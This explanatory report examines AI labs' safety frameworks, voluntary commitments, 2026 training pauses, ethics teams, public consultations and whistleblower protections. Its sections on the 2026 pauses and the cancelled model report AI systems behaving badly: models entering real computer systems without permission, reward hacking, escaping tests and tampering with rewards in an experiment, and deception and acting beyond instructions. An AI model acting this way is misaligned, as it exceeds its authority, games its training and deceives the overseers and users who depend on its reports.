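A promise to stop development is harder to keep than other safety commitments, and some companies never made one. METR found that all 12 frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for holding back a release and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for not releasing a dangerous model but none for stopping its development.

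### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote 65 weighted criteria and judged how fully each framework met them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion, which gave 51%. A company with the median score could nearly triple it by copying promises its rivals had already made. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined best was 75% and the median 20%. For risk analysis, the combined best was only 28%. Companies can borrow a system of internal audits from banks, but nobody has a well-tested way to estimate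 the risk from a new AI model.

No company scored 25% or more on stating how much risk it was willing to accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, which is similar to Khlaaf and West's complaint about safety cases. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so a lab could keep that commitment without ever pausing.

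The rubric rewards firm and detailed writing, so a company can score well with an excellent policy that it ignores, or badly despite careful testing if its published policy is vague. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores are best read as a measure of how easily an outsider could tell if a company broke its commitments.

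In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises sought by the Biden administration, on subjects such as testing, security and research on social risks. The companies had signed up between July 2023 and July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. Apple had signed a year after the first group, so it had only about five months to show evidence of action.

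The 16 companies scored an average of 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, and the other five averaged a little over half the points. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Others may have had good security but not disclosed it.

This rubric rewards disclosure, although only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large companies that publish a lot, had the six highest scores. Many of the indicators were also easy to satisfy. A company could earn points by offering prizes to people who found flaws in its systems, or by supporting AI education for students and workers. None of the 30 indicators required a company to delay or give up a product.

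Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83%, while Stelling and colleagues gave no framework more than 34%. The scores differ because the first study gave credit for public evidence of fairly easy steps, and the second gave credit for firm promises to take hard ones. Neither study could show whether a company would stop when stopping was expensive.

### Looser promises

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

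This makes some sense, because if criminals can already get help with an attack from an unprotected model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm. But it is easy to be safer than the least careful company. If a rival's filters stop 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 99% to 50% and still be well ahead. The public's protection would then depend on OpenAI's judgement that the extra risk was small. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead them all to weaken their standards.

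Anthropic originally made a stronger commitment, promising not to continue training more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It now promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

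Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. Anthropic was worried that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In 2023 it had hoped its promise would lead rivals to adopt similar safeguards, but by 2026 it was planning for rivals that pressed ahead regardless.

Whether a lone pause helps depends on how the other labs respond. Suppose five labs each run a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe this year, or about 10% in all. If one pauses and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls to about 8%. If the other four rush to win its customers and each runs a 2.5% risk as a result, the total goes back to about 10%. A lone pause is useless only if it makes the other labs considerably more dangerous. Anthropic could be right that it would, especially if a lab that falls behind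 also loses its influence on everyone else's safety work. But Anthropic is predicting how its rivals would behave, and it has an obvious commercial interest in believing that prediction.

The critics replied in July, when the Future of Life Institute published its Summer 2026 index. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, interviewed Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering. Tegmark recalled that the labs had once insisted "a promise is a promise". Nong said that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors paused too, that OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned their unilateral pledges.

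The reviewers were equally unimpressed by the labs' calls for a coordinated pause. No lab was willing to go first, and if each promises to stop once the others do, they can all keep their promises without stopping. None of the labs had said what would trigger the pause or who would decide that it had been triggered.

Anthropic still got the best grade of the nine companies, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On "existential safety", which includes whether a company has a convincing plan for keeping very powerful AI under control, no company scored above a C−. The index also faulted all nine companies for not running trials with people to measure whether their models make real-world harm easier. This is a little puzzling because METR had described Anthropic running such trials with novices on an earlier model. Anthropic may have stopped,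 or the reviewers may have meant a stricter kind of trial.

The reviewers wanted labs to make the pause a unilateral promise again. But Tegmark sympathised with people inside the labs, who feel trapped in a race, and said a company that stopped completely would lose out to its competitors. He thought the only lasting solution was binding standards for everyone. He therefore agrees with much of Anthropic's diagnosis, but disagrees that it should have been released from its promise before those standards existed.

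### What the labs gave up in 2026

The reviewers published their grades about a month before the labs began to report some expensive decisions. Anthropic had already made one in February, the same month it dropped its pause commitment. As Krishan recounts, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. It gave up a valuable customer to keep its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though these are separate from its safety framework and much narrower than its earlier ban on military uses.

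The other decisions were about how the labs train and release their models. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which takes place in simulated settings called environments.

| When | What the lab did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| **April** | Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month | Faulty environments were piling up faster than staff could fix them |
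| **7 August** | OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks |
| **Reported 18 August** | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
| **Reported 31 August** | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests |
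| **28 September** | OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions |

Almost all of this evidence comes from the labs' own statements. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, where the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it. Nobody outside the labs has measured how much training they gave up.

OpenAI did describe some of the costs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said that securing its research systems had caused great expense and delays. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company had also begun to monitor its models much more closely during training, on which it spends roughly another $20 for every $100 of computing it monitors.

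Anthropic gave up mostly staff time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and that its product teams stopped developing most new features. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments Anthropic was using and returned them to use only after fixing them.

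The interruptions were short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after restricting work on it, and Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing parts of their work, but neither was stopping.

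### Did the framework cause the pause?

OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the one most plausibly attributable to the frameworks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It announced restrictions the next day and cited the framework as the reason. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold, which the framework did not strictly require.

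Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI did not invoke its clause about rivals, although Anthropic's Mythos had already proved remarkably good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The clause may not have applied, because Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected partners, but a company looking for an excuse could still have tried to invoke it.

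OpenAI's restrictions were also looser than the framework's wording suggests. The framework called for a halt to further development, but OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. By 18 August some training and testing met those rules and was going ahead, while much of the other work was still on hold. OpenAI could argue that it had now specified the safeguards a Critical model needs, so the condition for a complete halt no longer applied. But it wrote those rules under time pressure, while a finished or nearly finished product was on hold until they were ready.

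OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, confirms that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations and kept its most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This is how a framework should work if the safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are, because there was no published Critical standard from before the summer to compare them with.

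OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to credit to the framework. The company attributed the pause to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's own account suggests that they were, because they address the kind of faults the incident exposed. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then strengthened the isolation between its research systems and the internet, and extended monitoring to training and tests that it had not been watching.

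The framework was less useful here because its thresholds cover a model's capabilities, while the trouble in the Hugging Face incident came from the agents' choices. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Astra's abilities made the problem more urgent, but the incident was probably the main reason for the pause.

Incidents explain Anthropic's August pause even more clearly. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which its models gained access to real computer systems during tests, after an outside tester's environment was accidentally left open to the internet. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with an Anthropic model. Anthropic presented its changes as a response to these events and did not claim that its scaling policy required them.

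Cotra likewise links both labs' slowdowns to the summer's misalignment incidents, and thinks each lab could slow down further without waiting for the other.

Anthropic's staff found the problems that led to the April freeze themselves. The freeze came months before those incidents, and there was no public campaign about training environments. In February, staff had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. It had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking.

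Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The experiment gives a good safety reason for the freeze, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason, because a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks is a worse programmer. METR later found that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the repairs may have been incomplete.

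### The cancelled model

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab giving up a product. OpenAI shelved the model after it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking with them first.

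OpenAI's framework bears on this only indirectly. Its three main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, not deception. But it requires the safeguards on a model that is highly capable in one of those areas to hold up even if the model tries to undermine them. That would be a strong reason to reject a deceptive successor to a model with Critical cyber abilities. However, Jain's reported remarks refer to a general standard of safety and don't mention the framework.

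Publicity doesn't explain the decision very well either, since OpenAI confirmed it only after the newspaper report. The company may have planned to announce it later, and a summer of alarming incidents had surely made its leaders more careful. But the simplest explanation is that the model did badly in OpenAI's own alignment tests and the company acted on the result. It also had a business reason. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model's main improvement was expected to be in handling tasks without human help, and customers can hardly leave a model to work alone if it deceives them about what it has done.

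The cost to OpenAI was probably moderate. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, so it already had new models to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an upgrade. A lab whose only competitive model had failed the same tests would have faced a much harder choice.

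On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. If OpenAI turns the guidelines into a firm rule, its next framework will cover the kind of danger that its current one largely missed.

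### Pacing

Public pressure is easiest to see in the words the labs used. Lab employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and when OpenAI later described its two-week pause as "pacing model development", Fortune noted the similar wording. Anthropic said that pacing within a company means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, while pacing across the industry means a system that stops companies from racing each other to lower standards. It said it wanted such a system as soon as possible.

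The distinction is useful, but it also makes it much easier for a lab to claim to be pacing itself. Under the first meaning, a lab is pacing itself if it spends a few weeks fixing its test environments, even if it then carries on as fast as before, which isn't what people who wanted AI to advance more slowly asked for.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said that OpenAI's pauses had hurt its competitive position, and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. They therefore proposed shared limits on how capable models may become before their developers show that the safeguards are adequate. They did not specify where the first limit should be or what a lab would have to do to pass it.

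## What happens when critics and the public are brought inside the lab?

OpenAI's own employees judged GPT-6.1 Astra too deceptive to release. Technology companies employ many people to raise such objections, and some of them used to criticise the industry from outside. Timnit Gebru co-wrote the Gender Shades audit before joining Google in 2018 to help lead its ethical AI team. Companies have also appointed boards of outside advisers and asked members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. These people get a hearing inside the company, but somebody else usually makes the decision.

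### Google's ethics board and its ethics researchers

In March 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise it on questions such as facial recognition. Its eight members were unpaid and would have met four times a year, and Google's product teams could have ignored their advice. One member quit within days. According to the Associated Press' *Real or artificial?*, more than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

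Many critics called the council ethics washing, but a company that only wanted to look good would presumably have picked less divisive advisers. The council had no power, but it collapsed because the employees objected to James's views. They would probably have protested harder if she had been able to veto products.

The ethical AI team was a more serious effort, and its researchers helped invent the model card. In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper warning that large language models used a lot of energy and absorbed biases from the internet. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google staff off it. Gebru replied that she would arrange to leave unless the company met certain conditions. Google said it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says it fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the team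 with her, and accused Mitchell of copying confidential files.

Hiring critics did not quiet them in this case. The paper came out a month later and became much better known than it would otherwise have been. That December, Gebru founded an independent research institute, becoming an outside critic again, now with several years' knowledge of how Google works.

### Teams that companies created and closed

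Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all broken up teams that worked on ethics or safety.

| Team | Created | What happened to it | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft, ethics and society** | By 2020 | Cut from about 30 people to seven by October 2022, closed in March 2023 | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| **Meta, Responsible AI** | 2019 | Split up in November 2023 | Mostly the generative AI team, partly AI infrastructure |
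| **OpenAI, Superalignment** | July 2023 | Closed in May 2024 | Other research teams |
| **OpenAI, AGI Readiness** | By 2024 | Closed in October 2024 | Other teams |
| **OpenAI, mission alignment** | September 2024 | Closed in early 2026 | Its seven staff joined other teams |
| **OpenAI, Preparedness** | October 2023 | Reportedly closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Separate leaders for each danger, under the head of safety |

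Meta had closed a related branch, Responsible Innovation, about a year before it disbanded the Responsible AI team, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. It also laid off some of the Responsible AI staff earlier in 2023 (TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*). The remaining staff were supposed to keep supporting responsible AI work from their new teams (Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023)).

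OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but former staff told *Fortune* in 2024 that the team never received it. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He now campaigns for outside audits.

When OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, it made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist" (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety work into research as its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). By mid-August, Achiam had left after about half a year in his new job, and the head of ethics had left after less than a year at the company. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior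 execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among that summer's departures, so OpenAI was changing its leadership generally before an expected stock-market listing.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about words. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. Both sides agree that different people now lead the work on biological, cyber and other dangers, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI still calls this a team, but Constantin objected in the original article that no single team has the whole picture any more.

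OpenAI restricted its work on Astra about a week after the team's reported closure, so the team's work evidently went on. Closing a team is therefore weak evidence that a lab has stopped caring about the problem. The closure matters more if the staff then report to a manager who has a product to launch.

### What ethics staff say about the job

The social scientists Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called people in these jobs "ethics owners", because companies make them responsible for ethics across the business. In a 2019 ethnography that Green drew on, they found that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley limited what ethics owners could do: that talented engineers can work out the right answer alone, that most problems have a technical solution, and that a company can't act against the market. These beliefs help explain why ethics owners are more willing to suggest a checklist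 than to object to a product.

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes a recorded meeting that shows how strong market pressure affected the company's ethics and society team. The meeting took place in late 2022, after Microsoft had cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told them that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider the cuts because the team worried about the harm Microsoft did to society. He refused, saying the pressures were still the same, and told them, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." About five months later, the company closed the team.

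*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that this is a general pattern. "Ethics suppression" means a company keeps its ethics reviews and principles, but they lose influence on decisions because reviewers have less time, responsibility is spread across departments, and reviewers can't stop a launch. Unlike ethics washing, it can happen even when the company's commitment to ethics is sincere. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and found that all four had visible ethics structures, but these were mostly advisory.

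The study can't establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews, and chose companies that were under heavy competitive pressure and already had a documented controversy. A test would need to include companies under less pressure or follow the same office as competition increased. The Microsoft recording is better evidence because the executive gave the reason himself, but it applies to only one team.

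### Does the office have any power?

Scholars at the Georgia Institute of Technology have proposed a way to tell whether an ethics office is merely symbolic. They borrow a theory of power within organisations from the 1970s, in which a department has power if it meets three conditions:

1. It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, for example by influencing which products to release when nobody knows how the public or regulators will react.
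2. The organisation can't easily replace it.
3. It is central, meaning that other departments' work depends on it and would soon suffer if it closed.

An office that fails any of these tests is merely symbolic, even if its staff are sincere and their advice is good. Google's council would clearly have failed. An outsider could ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused to give it, and whether other departments obey its decisions. If a company advertises its ethics office but won't answer, the scholars see that as a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not as proof.

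Before Microsoft released Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, its ethics and society team warned that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium could produce near-copies of the artist's work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their art. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

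The team also had a rare mix of engineers, designers and philosophers. One former employee said the team showed product staff how the company's AI principles applied to them, which they often couldn't see for themselves. But Microsoft kept three other groups working on responsible AI, so it evidently thought it could manage without this one.

The team did worst on the third condition. Microsoft cut most of the team in October 2022 and relaunched its search engine with AI a few months later. There is no sign that the cuts delayed anything. So by this test the team was symbolic at the end, although it may have had more power in 2020, when it was four times as large.

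That verdict is a little unfair to a team like this. A team that taught every designer to anticipate harm would gradually make itself unnecessary, and would then count as powerless under the test. The damage from closing an ethics office may also take years to appear, whereas the third condition depends on quick disruption. The test is better at detecting whether an office can stop something than whether it has taught anyone anything. The scholars also acknowledge that power isn't enough, because a powerful office can be understaffed, apply its principles only when convenient, or help cover up misconduct.

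### From "ethics" to "safety"

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied which of these subjects OpenAI discusses. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that mention ethics, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. Software counted 75 concepts, treating words such as "safe" and "safety" as one, and grouped related phrases into themes. The researchers then read the documents that used "ethics" or a related word. Some of the yearly counts for the website are below.

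| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethics** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| **Safety** | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| **Risk** | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| **Alignment** | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| **Governance** | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |

Use of "safety" and "risk" rose steeply, while "alignment" peaked in 2022 and "governance" in 2023. Only 16 of the 424 articles mentioned ethics. The article that mentioned it most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

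OpenAI published much more in 2023 and 2024 than before, so part of the rise in "safety" just reflects more text. The yearly figures for "ethics" may count articles rather than mentions, because they add up to 16, the number of articles that used the word, even though five of those articles used it more than once. This hardly matters, because no article used the word more than three times, so the total is at most 26 mentions.

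Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and that their results show significant ethics washing. The first claim is only partly right, since OpenAI never used the word "ethics" much and so had little to absorb. The second is odd, because a company that seldom mentions ethics can hardly use it as a disguise. OpenAI could be using "safety" as a disguise, but the researchers would have had to compare its words with its conduct to show this.

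The study gives stronger evidence about who influences the language. About 17% of OpenAI's research publications mentioned ethics, compared with 4% of its web articles. Of the three publications that used the word most, OpenAI wrote two with outside partners. Critics who work on discrimination or jobs may find fewer people at OpenAI who share their vocabulary. People there may still work on those problems, since someone can study bias without calling it ethics.

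### Asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic did so in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic's early models had learned partly from a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff wrote and that the models used to criticise and improve their own answers.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that a roughly representative sample of American adults voted on possible rules and could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements that had wide support, removed duplicates and reworded those that remained as instructions. About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility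 for disabled people.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social attributes tested and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic did not replace its product with this model, but it chose one principle from the exercise, which encouraged respect for disability rights, and announced in March 2024 that it had added this principle to the constitution for Claude 3.

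OpenAI's 2025 project concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process, which went roughly like this:

1. People in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 difficult prompts.
2. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.
3. Researchers, and another AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec.
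4. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is only indirect support for the Spec, because the participants never reviewed the Spec itself. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed with the participants half the time. The model had also learned from data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of the agreement may have come from that data rather than from the Spec.

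OpenAI said it would put the adopted changes into the next version of the Spec, though a model may still not follow the changed rules perfectly. OpenAI was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. The biggest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The reviewers had a fair reason to be cautious, because someone who likes a single persuasive political answer isn't thinking about what happens when a chatbot writes millions of them. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

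In both projects the public supplied ideas and the company chose among them, which is close to what Selznick called formal co-optation. The stakes were also low, since neither group voted on whether to release a model or how fast to build the next one. An earlier pilot with OpenAI, in June 2023, asked Americans which risks worried them most, and its organisers expected the answers to inform release criteria (OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). Letting the public influence those criteria would have been a bigger concession, but there is no well-known case of OpenAI holding back a model because of the pilot.

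A company that wanted to give the public more power could promise in advance to adopt any rule that, say, 70% of participants supported, or publish its reason for refusing. Participants could then at least see which of their decisions the company had overruled.

### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

The best argument for joining a company is that outsiders cannot see some faults. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the faulty training environments that its staff stopped using in April 2026, and outsiders would have needed OpenAI's permission to test GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases staff found a problem early enough for the company to act before customers used the model.

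A company's own researchers can also confirm a problem that outsiders noticed and help get it fixed. After users complained in 2020 that Twitter's cropping tool favoured white faces, the company's machine-learning ethics team measured the bias and published the results, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photos automatically. Elon Musk laid off most of the team after buying the company in 2022, but Twitter had already changed the product.

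Ordinary staff made up most of the Google employees who successfully protested against Project Maven and the 2019 council. They were numerous, and many were engineers whom Google would have struggled to replace, so they met the second condition of the power test better than most ethics offices do. A few hundred worried engineers may therefore have more power over a lab than its ethics team does, at least while engineers can easily find work elsewhere.

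Confidentiality agreements often stop staff from describing quieter successes, so it is hard to know how many there have been. When former staff talk, the company may dispute their account, as Microsoft does about Bing Image Creator. Microsoft could settle that dispute by publishing the team's memo with a list of what it changed before the launch.

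## Does voluntary adoption replace law or prepare it?

No law requires Microsoft to publish that memo. Most of the steps described so far, from system cards to embedded evaluators, began voluntarily, and companies can usually abandon voluntary steps. Critics who want commitments that are harder to drop have to ask for a law. Some of them worry that lawmakers will see the voluntary steps and conclude that the problem is being handled, while others expect lawmakers to learn from those steps what to require.

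### Doing just enough

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of how firms prevent a law from being passed. Firms first decide how far to cut their pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for regulation, which takes money and effort. Firms can avoid the law by cutting pollution just enough to make a campaign not worth it to them.

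Suppose campaigners want a law that would force AI labs to adopt ten safety measures. Each measure is worth $10 million to the campaigners and costs the labs $8 million, and a successful campaign costs the campaigners $40 million. If the labs do nothing, the campaigners can spend $40 million to gain $100 million, so they go ahead. If the labs adopt six measures voluntarily, the law would add only four more, worth $40 million, so the campaign would gain the campaigners nothing overall. The labs spend $48 million instead of $80 million.

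The campaigners are no worse off, because they get $60 million worth of safety without paying for a campaign, and a law would have left them with the same amount after campaign costs. Maxwell and his co-authors showed that under certain conditions voluntary action leaves both sides at least as well off as a law would, counting the cost of the political fight. But anyone who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign gets six measures instead of ten.

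The labs adopt more safety measures when their critics could win more easily. If a frightening incident cuts the cost of a campaign to $20 million, the labs need eight measures to prevent it. If industry lobbying raises the cost to $70 million, they need only three. The model fits a chimney filter better than a safety policy, because a factory seldom removes a filter it has paid for, while a lab can drop a policy once lawmakers turn to other issues.

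The economists found that firms cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which presumably made a law more likely. That supports half of the theory, that firms respond to the threat of a law. In 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested the other half, that voluntary action reduces demand for regulation, in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. Pessimists would expect this effect, though answers in an experiment may differ from what activists do after years of campaigning.

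### Reform inside the company and outside it

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about company boards. Several warned that corporate promises to look after workers and communities would deflect pressure for laws protecting them. Kovvali, in *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (2023), calls this the "stark choice" hypothesis and rejects it, because campaigners can seek seats for workers on company boards and a higher minimum wage at the same time. Kovvali also doubts that experienced reformers are naive enough to trade an achievable law for a weaker promise.

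Kovvali's more interesting point is that internal reform can change how large companies use their considerable political influence. A company that already meets a standard has less reason to fight a law requiring it, and may even want the law so that its rivals have to pay as well. Not everyone who supports internal reform hopes it will lead to legislation, though. Kovvali quotes the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton, who thought a private solution might "preempt a new wave of legislation and regulation".

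Pressure on companies can also help a law pass when the companies have not reformed at all. Young and Schwartz (2014), in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence*, describe five cases in which mass protest against powerful opponents of a reform contributed to a change in government policy. The protests made it harder for these opponents to keep resisting, so politicians faced less pressure from them. Five successes don't show how often the tactic fails, but they suggest looking at what a lab's lobbyists do after the lab adopts a demand, because the two theories predict different behavior. If the lab adopted the demand to avoid a law, it should keep opposing the law or try to weaken it.

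### The right to warn

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised within days. By the end of the month, OpenAI had released most former staff from these agreements and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

Thirteen people published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their complaint that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. It described all 13 as former OpenAI employees, but four still worked at OpenAI and two others came from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report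 illegal acts, and that many of the risks they worried about involved no illegal act.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to accept four principles. California later made parts of them binding in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI conceded | What SB 53 requires |
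|---|---|---|
| No contracts or threats to earned pay that stop people criticising a company over risks | Release of most former staff from their agreements, and no cancelling of vested shares | No contracts that stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts | A hotline, and a published policy on raising concerns | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with monthly updates for the person who used it |
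| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Former staff may criticise the company, but must still keep its secrets | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI made its most valuable concession before the letter appeared, so the credit belongs mainly to the press and the former employees who spoke to reporters. The letter may have had more effect on the law, by giving legislators a list of demands from people who knew the labs.

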